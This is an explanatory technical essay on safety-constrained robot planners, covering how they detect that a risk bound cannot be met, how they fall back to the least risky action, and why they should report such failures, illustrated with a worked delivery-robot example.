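# What a planner should do when it cannot meet its safety constraint: least-risk fallback and failure reporting

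## Risk bounds, and how a planner can fail to meet one

A safety-constrained planner is a program that looks for the most useful course of action among those whose chance of failure stays under a limit the operator sets in advance. Researchers have designed such planners for self-driving cars, small aircraft, underwater vehicles and lunar rovers, where a failure can mean a collision or the loss of the vehicle. Sometimes no available action meets the limit, but the planner must still choose one because the vehicle is still on the road or in the crater.

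### What a planner does

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, which describe the robot's situation (such as its location and battery charge), and actions, which move the robot from one state to another with known probabilities. Each step gives a reward, a number that measures how useful the step was. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, and most models shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 five steps from now counts as about 7.7.

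The planner produces a policy, which is a rule that specifies what action to take after each possible history of actions and observations. A fixed route is a simple policy. A better one has branches, such as "turn back if the street is blocked, otherwise go on". A policy can also be randomised, which means that after some histories it assigns a probability to each action and the robot chooses at random according to those probabilities.

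A risk bound also needs a definition of failure. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) marks certain states as failure states, such as those in which the robot is destroyed, and defines risk as the probability that a policy ever reaches one. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) counts a run as a failure if its total payoff ends up below a threshold. The second definition reduces to the first if each state includes the payoff earned so far, because a run that ends with too low a payoff then ends in a failure state. Under both definitions, risk is a property of a whole policy, so two policies with the same first action can carry quite different risks.

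In an MDP, the planner knows the current state. Real robots rely on cameras and position estimates, which are sometimes wrong. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the planner receives observations that depend probabilistically on the true state. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the robot might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Suppose a robot at a crossing starts with a belief of 50% red and 50% green, and its camera reports "green" 90% of the time when the light is green and 20% of the time when it is red. After one report of "green", the probability of green is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that the light is red.

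That figure is accurate only if the error rates used to compute it are accurate. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and up to nine passengers were injured, as Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reported. Its operator, Starship Technologies, blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A camera that errs 20% of the time in daylight may err far more often next to a bright advertisement. If the planner still uses the 20% rate there, its belief will be wrong even though the calculation is correct.

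Computing an action for every possible history is feasible only in small problems, so many planners plan from the present situation, act once, and then plan again. A common method is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and stores them as a tree with the present at its root. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) describes its four stages. The program follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new node, estimates what would happen from there (often by simulating a simple default policy), and uses the result to update the estimates along the path. In a POMDP, the branches stand for actions and observations, and the program starts each simulation from a state sampled from its current belief (*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, 2026). The program repeats the four stages until time runs out. In their 2018 experiments,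 Chatterjee and colleagues allowed five seconds for the first decision and a tenth of a second for each later one, so a planner can end up estimating payoff and risk from a fairly small sample of futures.

### The constrained problem

With these parts in place, the problem is short to state. Write α for the risk bound, the highest risk the operator has agreed to. The planner should

maximise the expected payoff of π, over all policies π, subject to risk(π) ≤ α.

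A policy is feasible if it satisfies the condition, and a problem is feasible if at least one policy does. The minimum achievable risk is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from the current situation. The problem is feasible if this minimum is at most α, and infeasible otherwise.

A risk bound is useful because a policy's expected payoff does not show how its payoffs are distributed. Chatterjee and colleagues compare two policies. The first yields 10,000 with probability 1/100, the second yields 100 with probability 99/100, and each otherwise yields nothing. The first has the higher expected payoff, 100 against 99, but yields nothing 99 times in 100.

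Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, want users to be able to order an automated aircraft to go "to A through B within 30 minutes" with less than a 0.001% probability of failure. Meeting such a bound usually involves a trade-off. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, planned a simulated drive for a solar-powered rover, once without regard to risk and once with a risk bound of 2%. In the plan without a bound, the risk of losing the rover reached 23% near the first stop. In the bounded plan, the risk never exceeded 1.7%, but the route was about half a kilometre longer and took about two and a half hours more.

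An older approach subtracts a large penalty from the payoff whenever the machine fails, instead of setting a bound on risk. Ono and colleagues point out that this cannot guarantee any particular probability of failure. The penalty determines how much extra payoff justifies a given increase in the probability of failure, so the resulting risk depends on the options available in each situation.

A more closely related model is the constrained MDP, which limits expected cost. Kurečka and colleagues work with this version, and it is easy to confuse with a bound on risk. Suppose one policy always incurs a cost of 5, and another incurs a cost of 500 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 5, so a limit of 5 allows both. A chance constraint, which limits probability, can distinguish them. For example, a rule that the cost may exceed 50 in at most one run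 out of two hundred allows the first policy and excludes the second. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) prefer chance constraints because a limit on expected cost may fail to control rare, very costly runs. Chance constraints are harder to handle mathematically because they depend on how the total cost is distributed over whole runs, whereas expected costs can be added from step to step.

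Ayton and Williams (2018) note in *Vulcan* that expected cost equals the probability of failure if failure costs exactly 1, everything else costs 0, and failure ends the mission. Methods built to bound expected cost can therefore bound risk in this case, but with any other scale of costs, a bound on expected cost gives the operator a different guarantee.

### How a bound comes to be out of reach

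An operator can set a risk bound that no plan can meet, most obviously a bound of zero. Ono and colleagues observe that there is typically some chance of a disturbance big enough to push a vehicle off any safe path. Similarly, Lamarre and colleagues write that the lunar rover, however large its battery, might meet enough faults in permanent shadow to run out of energy. Any other bound below the minimum achievable risk is also impossible to meet, though less obviously so, and improving the planner will not help. It is also hard to choose a good bound in advance. Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control*, remark that high values increase risk and low ones reduce efficiency.

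A problem can also start out feasible and become infeasible through bad luck. The simulated rover met a fault every five kilometres on average, and each fault delayed it by ten hours. On a longer drive with a 5% bound, two rovers each visited both scientific targets and suffered six faults. One still reached safety, but the other fell out of reach of the safe region, and from there its minimum achievable risk was 1. This loss does not show that the plan was faulty, since a 5% bound allows up to one such loss in twenty. The bound limits the risk calculated before any faults occur, and that calculation already includes the outcomes in which the rover is lost. Kurečka and colleagues make the same point about cost, noting that a 50/50 gamble that costs C when lost adds at least C/2 to a policy's expected cost, however the gamble turns out.

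A change in the environment is worse than bad luck because it makes the planner's model wrong, whereas the model already included the unlucky event with a small probability. Brüdigam and colleagues use the example of a car avoiding a bicycle whose behaviour is uncertain. Their controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step, on the assumption that the cyclist will stay within a certain range. If that range widens partway through, there may be no steering or braking command that still satisfies the constraint. The earlier risk figures are also out of date, so the planner has to revise its model before it can calculate how far it exceeds the bound.

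The remaining cause is conflict between constraints. In the opening example of *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and a car behind it can stay inside the lane markings or make progress, but not both. In a more dangerous example from *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026), a car is waiting at a red light behind two stationary vehicles when an out-of-control vehicle approaches fast from the rear, and the way out may be an emergency lane that traffic rules forbid it to use. In Lu and Yi's formulation, each constraint has its own permitted probability of violation, and a policy is feasible only if it meets every limit. Each limit may be achievable on its own even though no policy meets them all.

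### A delivery robot with no way under 5%

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot is in live traffic with a risk bound of α = 0.05 and has three possible actions.

The robot can creep forward, which brings it to a good state, G, with probability 0.8 and a bad state, B, with probability 0.2. It can tell on arrival which state it is in. In G it can park, with no risk and no payoff, or continue its delivery, with a risk of 0.04 and a payoff of 10. In B its lowest possible risk is 0.4, and the payoff is 0.

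It can take the direct road, which has a risk of 0.12 and a payoff of 20, or it can stop now. Stopping in live traffic has a higher risk, 0.15, and no payoff.

To find the minimum achievable risk, work backwards. In G the least risky choice is to park, at risk 0. In B the best available is 0.4. Creeping therefore has a minimum risk of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The full set of options looks like this, with the robot taking its least risky action whenever it lands in B:

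| Policy | Risk | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Creep, then park if in G | 0.08 | 0 |
| Creep, then carry on if in G | 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.112 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Direct road | 0.12 | 20 |
| Stop now | 0.15 | 0 |

The lowest risk in the table is 0.08, so the robot cannot meet its bound of 0.05. Randomising does not help, because the risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the risks in the table, and that average cannot be below 0.08.

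When the bound can be met, randomising can raise the expected payoff considerably. If the operator had set α = 0.10, the only deterministic policy within the bound would be to creep and park, which has a payoff of 0. A fair coin toss between that policy and the direct road has a risk of exactly 0.10 and an expected payoff of 10. Chatterjee and colleagues saw a similar gap in one of their simulated mazes, where a randomised policy had an expected payoff of 1,166.8 and a deterministic one had 645 under the same risk bound. Even if the robot starts with a feasible plan under the looser bound of 0.10, it might creep, land in B, and then face a risk of 0.4.

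If a planner uses a penalty for failure instead of a risk bound, it will not report that every option is more dangerous than the operator agreed to. It simply returns the action that scores best, which is the direct road if the penalty is below 500 and creeping and parking if it is above 500.

An explicit bound at least lets the planner detect that it has a problem, but it must then settle several questions quickly. Is 0.08 the lowest achievable risk, or only the lowest that a hurried search found? If every action breaks the bound, which should the planner take, and should the direct road's reward of 20 affect the choice? Will there be time to compute a fallback, or must one be ready already? After the robot has crept forward and reached G, how much risk may it take from there?

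Planners also differ in whether they report that they cannot meet the bound. The rover algorithm of Lamarre and colleagues returns "infeasible" if its estimate of the lowest risk at the start of the mission exceeds the bound, and Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED" when no policy passes its safety test. The 2018 planner of Chatterjee and colleagues instead switches to minimising risk and continues. Its designers note that it does this "silently", which "might not be the preferred option for safety-critical applications." They add that the algorithm could report the failure, since it detects when it cannot guarantee the bound.

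## Finding out whether the bound can be met

A planner usually has to determine from an unfinished search whether it can meet its bound. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the delivery robot's minimum risk of 0.08 because the problem was tiny. On a real vehicle, the planner has only an estimate of the minimum achievable risk, and that estimate can be too high or too low.

### Three verdicts

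It helps to keep two estimates instead of one. Let L be a number that the minimum achievable risk is certain not to fall below, and U a number that it is certain not to exceed. Comparing them with the bound α gives one of three verdicts:

- If U ≤ α, some policy meets the bound.
- If L > α, meeting the bound is impossible.
- If L ≤ α < U, the answer is unknown.

The planner can show that the bound can be met by finding one policy that meets it, but to show that this is impossible, it has to rule out every policy. A single unexplored action keeps L at zero.

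The rows below show how a search might go for the delivery robot under its bound of 0.05 and under the looser bound of 0.10. Each row adds to the results from earlier rows.

| What the search establishes | L | U | Verdict at α = 0.05 | Verdict at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Stopping has risk 0.15, the direct road 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | unknown | unknown |
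| In G, parking has no risk | 0 | 0.12 | unknown | unknown |
| In B, the lowest risk is between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | impossible | can be met |
| In B, the lowest risk is exactly 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | impossible | can be met |

The fourth row is enough to decide both cases. Creeping leads to B one time in five, so its lowest risk lies between 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the other two actions are riskier. The last row gives exact figures but changes neither answer. For the 5% bound, the search only had to show that the risk in B is above 0.25. A bound of 0.08 would have been much harder to judge, because the search would have had to find the minimum exactly.

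A simple way to get both estimates for a fixed policy is to look a limited number of steps ahead and bound the risk after that. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) does this for the probability of ever reaching a given set of states, which here would be the failure states. For example, if a policy has a 0.03 probability of failing within ten steps and a 0.04 probability of being undecided by then (not failed, but still able to fail), its risk is between 0.03 and 0.07. If the planner also knows that no undecided state has a risk above 0.5, the upper estimate drops to 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the policy meets a 5% bound.

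Choosing among policies is harder when the robot is unsure of its own state. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that maintains lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability of reaching a target. If every run ends either safely or in failure, the target can be "ends safely". The minimum achievable risk is then 1 minus the best chance of success, so the lower bound on success gives U and the upper bound gives L. The algorithm grows a graph of the beliefs the robot might hold. On each trial it uses the current bounds to choose which actions and observations to follow, then updates the bounds of the beliefs it visited. Ho and colleagues note that a solution can also be used to determine whether any policy exceeds a given probability of reaching the target, which is the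 feasibility question. They criticize recent methods that compute only a lower bound on success, because that bound alone doesn't show how close the result is to the optimum.

Discounting, which planners routinely apply to rewards, makes this calculation wrong. Ho and colleagues show that if the best policy reaches the target after n steps with probability p, a discount factor γ can shrink the computed value to γⁿp. With γ = 0.95, a 90% chance of getting home in 20 steps becomes about 32%. A planner that treated the remaining 68% as risk would wrongly report that a reasonable bound can't be met. Without discounting, a search can loop indefinitely among the same few beliefs, and much of their algorithm is designed to handle this. If the number of steps is unlimited, finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm works in every case, so some verdicts may stay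 unknown however long the search runs. With a fixed number of steps there are finitely many histories, so an answer can be computed in principle.

### How RAMCP keeps its upper estimate

RAMCP, the planner that Chatterjee and colleagues published in 2018, uses a fixed number of steps and maintains U but not L. The name stands for "risk-aware POMCP", and POMCP is a well-known tree search method for POMDPs. A run fails if its total payoff is below a threshold τ. The search starts with U = 1, as if every run would fail.

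The planner then runs its tree-search simulations, each stopping at the step limit. If a simulation's payoff falls short of τ, U does not change. If it reaches τ, the planner copies the simulation's history of actions and observations into a second tree, the explicit tree, which holds only successful histories and their earlier stages.

The end of a successful history gets U = 0. This is legitimate because Chatterjee and colleagues assume that the robot can observe its rewards, so two runs with the same history have the same payoff. The planner then works back towards the root. For a history h and an action a it computes

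U_a(h) = 1 − Σₒ p(o | h, a) · (1 − U(hao)),

where p(o | h, a) is the probability of observing o after taking action a, and hao is the history extended by that action and observation. A continuation missing from the explicit tree still has U = 1 and adds nothing to the sum. The planner sets U(h) to the smallest U_a(h), because it can choose its action but not what it will observe.

Suppose that the delivery robot's run clears τ exactly when there is no accident. In the first successful simulation, the robot creeps forward, lands in G and parks. U is now 0 for G and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for creeping, since the planner still counts B as certain failure. In another simulation, the robot gets safely down the direct road. That outcome has probability 0.88, so U is 0.12 for both the direct road and the root. Eventually the search finds the safe continuations from B, which have a total probability of 0.6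 under the best action there. U for creeping is then 1 − 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.08.

The planner calculates the figures 0.8 and 0.88 from the model, not by counting simulations. A single lucky run can add a history to the explicit tree, but the planner then calculates that history's exact probability. This makes U a true bound, but it slows the planner. Chatterjee and colleagues name the exact belief updates as their main obstacle. One of their mazes had 3 actions, 43 possible observations and 30 steps, which allows up to about 10⁶³ sequences of actions and observations, and U falls only as the search finds successful ones. They suggest replacing the exact updates with a sampled approximation, which would be faster but would weaken the guarantee.

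### "Cannot guarantee" does not mean "impossible"

Just before it selects an action, RAMCP compares U at the root with the risk bound α. If U is higher, it falls back to minimising risk. With α = 0.05, the robot would fall back whether the search stopped with U at 0.2, 0.12 or 0.08. With α = 0.10, it would still fall back if the search stopped at 0.12, even though a policy with a risk of 0.08 exists. In both cases, the fallback shows only that the search has not found a policy that meets the bound. Chatterjee and colleagues accurately write that the algorithm detects when it "cannot guarantee meeting the original risk-constraint", but their heading for the remark, "No feasible solution", overstates what the algorithm can establish.

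Their Lemma 2 guarantees that at any point in the search, even after a tenth of a second, some policy has a risk no higher than U at the root. It also guarantees that the probability of U reaching the minimum achievable risk tends to 1 as the time allowed grows without limit, but it does not bound how far above the minimum U may be after a short search.

Theorem 2 extends this to the robot's later actions. If u is the value of U at the root after the first search, the probability that the rest of the run ends below τ is at most max{u, α}. The bound is the larger of the two because a planner whose risk is below α may accept more risk, up to α, for a higher payoff. With u = 0.08 and α = 0.10, the robot may therefore run a risk of up to 10%. With u = 0.12 and α = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a risk of at most 12%, provided the model is right, which is higher than the 5% the operator asked for.

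The published RAMCP pseudocode handles one case badly. If the search finds no successful history, U at the root is still 1, and the action-selection procedure takes the action with the highest estimated payoff and sets the risk bound for the next step to 1. A planner with no evidence of safety therefore behaves like one with no safety constraint. There is some logic to this, since the planner has no basis for judging one action less risky than another, but implementations should send this case to a fallback prepared in advance.

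RAMCP could keep a lower estimate, L, too if it also stored the histories that end below τ. A failed history would get L = 1 and anything unexplored would get L = 0. L for an action would be the average of L over its observations, weighted by their probabilities, and L at the root would be the smallest value over all actions, including untried ones. In a large problem, L at the root might stay at zero for a long time, but it would sometimes let the planner report that a bound is impossible to meet, which the planner can never do using U alone.

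### Underestimates and early stopping

An earlier planner, RAO\*, approaches the minimum risk from below. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) describes a search that uses heuristics, which are quick estimates for the parts of the problem not yet explored. One heuristic estimates reward and steers the search. Another estimates risk and is admissible, meaning here that it never overstates the risk. RAO\* expands a graph of beliefs step by step and uses the risk heuristic to cut branches that violate the constraint (*Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019).

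The planner should use an underestimate of risk to decide which branches to cut. If the underestimate is above the bound, the planner can discard the branch permanently, and if it can discard every action at the root, the bound cannot be met. A search that runs to completion also returns an optimal deterministic policy. The search can leave out randomised policies and still determine whether the bound can be met, because randomising cannot lower the minimum risk.

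Underestimating risk is dangerous when the search stops early, as Chatterjee and colleagues show with an example in which the bound is 2/3. RAO\* runs out of time after exploring every relevant state except one, u. A simple heuristic gives u a risk of 0, so the best policy appears to have a risk of 1/4, and the planner adopts it. But any deterministic policy with the same choice of action has a risk of 3/4, which exceeds the bound. The other 1/2 comes from paths through u, which the search had counted as safe only because it had not explored them.

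An upper estimate would have counted those paths as failures and come to at least 3/4, so the planner would not have declared the policy safe. RAMCP can raise a false alarm if it is interrupted, whereas RAO\* can wrongly declare a policy safe.

Better heuristics would narrow the gap, but Ayton and Williams observe that strong ones are hard to develop when the environment is not well known. They also note that in the worst case RAO\* must recompute its optimal policy every time it adds new states, and can end up going through every possible policy. In an unfamiliar environment, the search is therefore more likely to stop early, and the figure it has at that point is more likely to be far from correct.

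### Actions that survive pruning

Even a correct pruning test can leave unsafe actions in place. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, restate the test that RAO\* uses. Let r(b) be the probability, under belief b, that the robot is already in a failure state. Let wⱼ be the probability of the j-th possible observation, given that the robot is safe now, and bⱼ the belief it would lead to. If an action is feasible, then

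Σⱼ wⱼ r(bⱼ) ≤ (α − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)).

The left side is the chance of failing on the next step, and the right side is the risk still allowed, given that the robot has survived so far. An action that violates the inequality cannot be part of a feasible policy. An action that satisfies it may still be infeasible, because the left side leaves out everything after the next step. Suppose that the delivery robot is safe now and that, of the 0.4 risk in B, only 0.1 occurs on arrival. Creeping then has a next-step risk of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which passes a 5% test even though every policy that starts by creeping has a risk of at least 8%. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the planner must still check every action that passes.

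Their alternative changes the constraint. A chance constraint averages over future observations. In their example, the robot's chance of being safe is 0.1, 1 or 1 after three equally likely observations. The average is 0.7, so the action meets a requirement of 0.7, even though the robot is very likely unsafe after one of the three. Under their strictest setting, every future belief must reach 0.7 on its own, so the first observation makes the action fail. For the delivery robot, creeping and parking satisfies an overall bound of 10%, but if the bound must also hold afresh from every later belief, the robot violates it as soon as it lands in B. An operator needs to know which kind of constraint the planner is checking to interpret a report of "infeasible".

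In the later paper *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2025) delete an action as soon as the search finds an unsafe belief beneath it, and remove its contribution from the estimates higher up the tree. The tree then contains only actions with no unsafe belief among the futures sampled so far. They also check the belief after the action but before the observation. If the chance of being safe is too low there, at least one observation must lead to an unsafe belief, possibly one the search never sampled. Passing this check is again necessary but not sufficient for every resulting belief to be safe, as the average of 0.7 above shows.

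The method also assumes that a safe action is always available. Zhitnikov and Indelman write that a feasible action always exists because the robot can always do nothing. That may be true of a slow robot in an empty room, but for the delivery robot in live traffic, doing nothing is the most dangerous of its three actions.

### Learned estimates and a moving threshold

Some recent planners learn to predict risk. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) runs many simulated episodes, labels each by whether it ended in failure, and trains a neural network to predict failure from a summary of the robot's belief. During planning, the network estimates the risk beyond the edge of the search tree. If an action has an immediate failure probability p and the network estimates the later risk at p′, the combined estimate is p + δ(1 − p)p′, where δ discounts future risk. The planner averages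 this over simulations to get F, its risk estimate for the action.

F is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the network can err in either direction, a δ below 1 lowers F, and averaging over actions that the search merely tried out tends to raise it. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that nobody knows how large the error becomes when the real world differs from the simulator. They add that an action the planner first judged safe can turn out to be dangerous when the search returns to it, after it has already influenced the other estimates.

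The planner accepts an action if F is at or below a threshold, which starts at the operator's target, Δ₀. When the latest F is above the threshold, the planner raises the threshold by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a step size; otherwise it lowers the threshold by ηΔ₀. It then clips the threshold to the range between the lowest and highest F among the available actions, and it never applies a threshold stricter than Δ₀. Moss and colleagues say that the clipping guarantees "that at least one action is available for selection".

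When no action meets the target, the planner loosens the target. Suppose the delivery robot's estimates are exactly right at 0.08, 0.12 and 0.15, with Δ₀ = 0.05 and η = 0.1. One estimate above the threshold raises it by 0.095, to 0.145. Creeping now passes, but so does the direct road. The planner chooses among passing actions mainly by their value and how often the search visited them, so it may well choose the direct road for its payoff of 20. Each estimate below the threshold lowers it by only 0.005, so it takes six of these in a row to exclude the direct road again. After the first increase, the planner is working to 14.5% although the operator asked for 5%, and the algorithm does not distinguish this from normal operation.

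Moss and colleagues had good reason to use the moving threshold, because a strict limit can leave the search with nothing to try. In a task where an agent must work out its position and stop at a goal, with a target failure rate of 1%, the full system failed in 1% of 100 runs and a version with a fixed limit failed in 66%. In a simulated carbon dioxide storage task with a 5% target, the rates were 5% and 69%. These results strongly support using the moving threshold for training and search, but they do not show that it tests feasibility. As Moss and colleagues acknowledge, adapting the safety level while planning with approximations may lead to deviations from the target.

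When they chose actions in the stopping task using only the failure network and looking one step ahead, the agent failed in 80% of runs, though the same approach had no failures in the other two tasks. It would be safer to use the network's estimate to decide where to search and a calculated U to decide whether the bound is met. If calculating U is too slow, the planner can instead simulate one fixed policy repeatedly to get a statistical bound on its risk. It needs 59 runs without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the policy's risk in the simulator is below 5%. At a minimum, the planner can compare the lowest F at the root with the original Δ₀ and record when that F is higher.

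### When the verdict is still unknown

More searching will not always show whether the bound can be met, because the planner may be uncertain about the model itself. Suppose the delivery robot has two plausible models of state B, one with a lowest risk of 0.4 and the other with 0.2. The minimum achievable risk is 0.08 under the first model and 0.04 under the second, so the robot can meet the 5% bound only if the second is correct. It can find out which model is correct only by getting more information about B.

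Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle this kind of uncertainty by drawing a set of plausible models and requiring a policy to satisfy the constraint, a limit on expected cost, in every one. They write that without assumptions about how the system behaves, "no policy can be certified as safe". They therefore have to assume at the outset that some policy is safe under all the models their prior knowledge allows, and their method does not test whether such a policy exists.

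If time runs out before the planner has determined whether it can meet the bound, it should act as though it cannot, because wrongly treating the bound as met is the worse mistake. That would expose people to a risk the operator refused, without any warning. Falling back unnecessarily usually loses some payoff and raises a false alarm. Enough false alarms would lead operators to ignore real ones, but unnecessary fallbacks are easier to notice and correct.

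An unneeded fallback can also increase risk. Suppose α = 0.10 and the search stops at U = 0.12, when the action with the lowest known risk is the direct road. The robot takes it and runs a 12% risk, though another second of searching might have found the policy with 8%. If the robot is parked in G, it can search for as long as necessary, but in live traffic the planner should treat waiting as an action with its own risk. The planner should use any extra time on simulations that could change its conclusion about whether the bound can be met. Once it knows the exact risks of stopping and of the direct road, it should concentrate on simulating what happens in B.

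The planner should also record "unknown" and "impossible" as separate results. An operator who is told that a bound is impossible to meet may raise it or cancel the trip, and either would be a mistake if the search had only run out of time.

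## Choosing the least risky action

When a planner cannot find a policy within the risk bound, it usually chooses the policy with the lowest achievable risk. If several policies tie, it takes the one with the highest expected payoff.

### Risk first, payoff second

For the delivery robot with a 5% bound, the first stage is enough to choose an action. The robot should creep forward and park because that has the lowest risk, 0.08. The direct road's payoff of 20 doesn't affect the choice. Stopping at once is the worst option because it has the highest risk and no payoff, although many people would assume it is the safe default.

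Payoff would matter if the robot had a second safe option in the good state G, such as handing over the parcel at the kerb for a payoff of 3. Both policies would then have a risk of 0.08, and the robot should hand over the parcel.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) makes the rule precise for tasks in which even the best policy may reach a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. In one of its examples, climbing Mount Everest, every plan carries some chance of death. If death has infinite cost, every plan has infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot be used to rank the plans. The paper instead ranks plans by their probability of reaching the goal, and breaks ties by the expected cost of the runs that reach it.

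Their algorithm makes two passes. The first computes P\*(s), the best achievable chance of success from each state s, and deletes every action that does not achieve it. The second finds the lowest-cost policy among the remaining actions, using probabilities conditioned on success. If an action leads from s to s′ with probability T, the conditioned probability is T · P\*(s′) / P\*(s). For the delivery robot, success means having no accident. Its best chance of success is 0.92 at the start, 1 in G and 0.6 in the bad state B. Only creeping achieves 0.92 at the start, so the first pass deletes the other two actions. Given that the run succeeds, the chance that creeping led to G is 0.8 × 1 / 0.92, or about 87%.

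This way of breaking ties ignores the costs a run incurs before it fails. Two policies tie if they are equally likely to fail and cost the same when they succeed, even if one blocks a tram line for an hour before failing. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* uses a criterion that separates them. It also maximises the chance of success first, but then counts the cost of failed runs too, up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable, as *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains. This criterion seems the better choice for a fallback, since the chance of failure is already higher than the operator agreed to.

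Exact ties are rare when the planner has only estimates of risk. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) describes a controller that generates several candidate paths and filters them by one objective at a time, each time keeping every candidate within a set tolerance of the best. For the delivery robot, a tolerance below 0.032 leaves only creeping and parking. A tolerance between 0.032 and 0.04 also admits creeping and carrying on, which the planner chooses for its payoff of 8. From 0.04 upwards, it chooses the direct road. The tolerance is therefore extra risk that the planner may take for a higher payoff, and the operator should set it. If the planner applies the tolerance again at every step, the extra risk can add up to more than the operator intended.

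The two-stage rule is a poor way to plan when the planner can meet the bound. Under the looser bound of 10%, the robot would still park for a payoff of 0 instead of taking the coin toss that earns 10 on average. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows the same difference in a path-planning example. The risk-first planner avoids the unsafe region entirely, while a planner with a nonzero bound cuts through part of it to reach the goal sooner, a risk the operator accepted by setting that bound.

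### Subtracting a penalty for risk

The older approach of penalising failure gives each policy a single score, payoff − λ × risk, where the weight λ is the size of the penalty. The scores for the delivery robot depend heavily on λ:

| Policy | λ = 400 | λ = 500 | λ = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep, then park if in G | −32 | −40 | −48 |
| Creep, then carry on if in G | −36.8 | −48 | −59.2 |
| Direct road | −28 | −40 | −52 |
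| Stop now | −60 | −75 | −90 |

The direct road scores highest when λ is below 500, and creeping and parking scores highest when λ is above 500, because the direct road's extra payoff of 20 divided by its extra risk of 0.04 is 500. Creeping and carrying on never scores highest, even though it is safer than the direct road and has a higher payoff than parking. A planner that uses a penalty can miss such compromises whatever its weight. In tests of robot motion planning, *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning* (2019) found a weighted-sum planner "highly sensitive" to its weight and to the start and goal positions. For some positions, the planner missed the optimal path even after a systematic search for a good weight.

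Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of the type they study has a finite penalty threshold above which the penalty method and the two-stage rule have exactly the same optimal policies. The penalty version is easier to solve, and on their 21 benchmark problems it was at least ten times as fast. They used a penalty of 500, which was high enough every time. The delivery robot's threshold is also 500, but this is a coincidence.

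Below the threshold there is no such assurance. In one of their examples, an action costs 1 and has a 50% chance of reaching a dead end, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a dead-end penalty of 4, the first action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second's, so the planner ranks them equally even though only the second is certain to reach the goal.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty λ, though they say that a good value is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem. Guessing is harder when a robot meets new situations and nobody is there to inspect them. λ guarantees the least risky choice only if it exceeds the extra payoff divided by the extra risk for every riskier alternative. If the direct road paid 200 instead of 20, the threshold would be 5,000. If it still paid 20 but had a risk of 0.081, the threshold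 would be 20,000. A penalty that worked in every test can therefore be too small once the robot is in use, and the score would not show that.

### Slack variables

The same problem arises in model predictive control (MPC), the method that steers the car around the bicycle in Brüdigam and colleagues' example. At each step, the controller plans a short sequence of inputs, such as steering and braking commands, and applies only the first. If no sequence satisfies the constraints, the calculation has no solution and the controller has no command to send. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists disturbances, an inaccurate model and errors in the estimated state as causes.

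The common remedy is a slack variable, which measures how far the controller breaks a constraint. Suppose a car must stay at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist. The controller changes this to "at least 1.5 − ξ metres", where the slack ξ is zero or more, and adds a penalty on ξ to the objective it minimises. If the car can get no further away than 1.2 metres, the original constraint cannot be met, but the relaxed one can, with ξ at least 0.3. *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) relaxes only the limits on the system's state. Limits on the inputs stay hard, because a brake cannot exceed its physical capacity.

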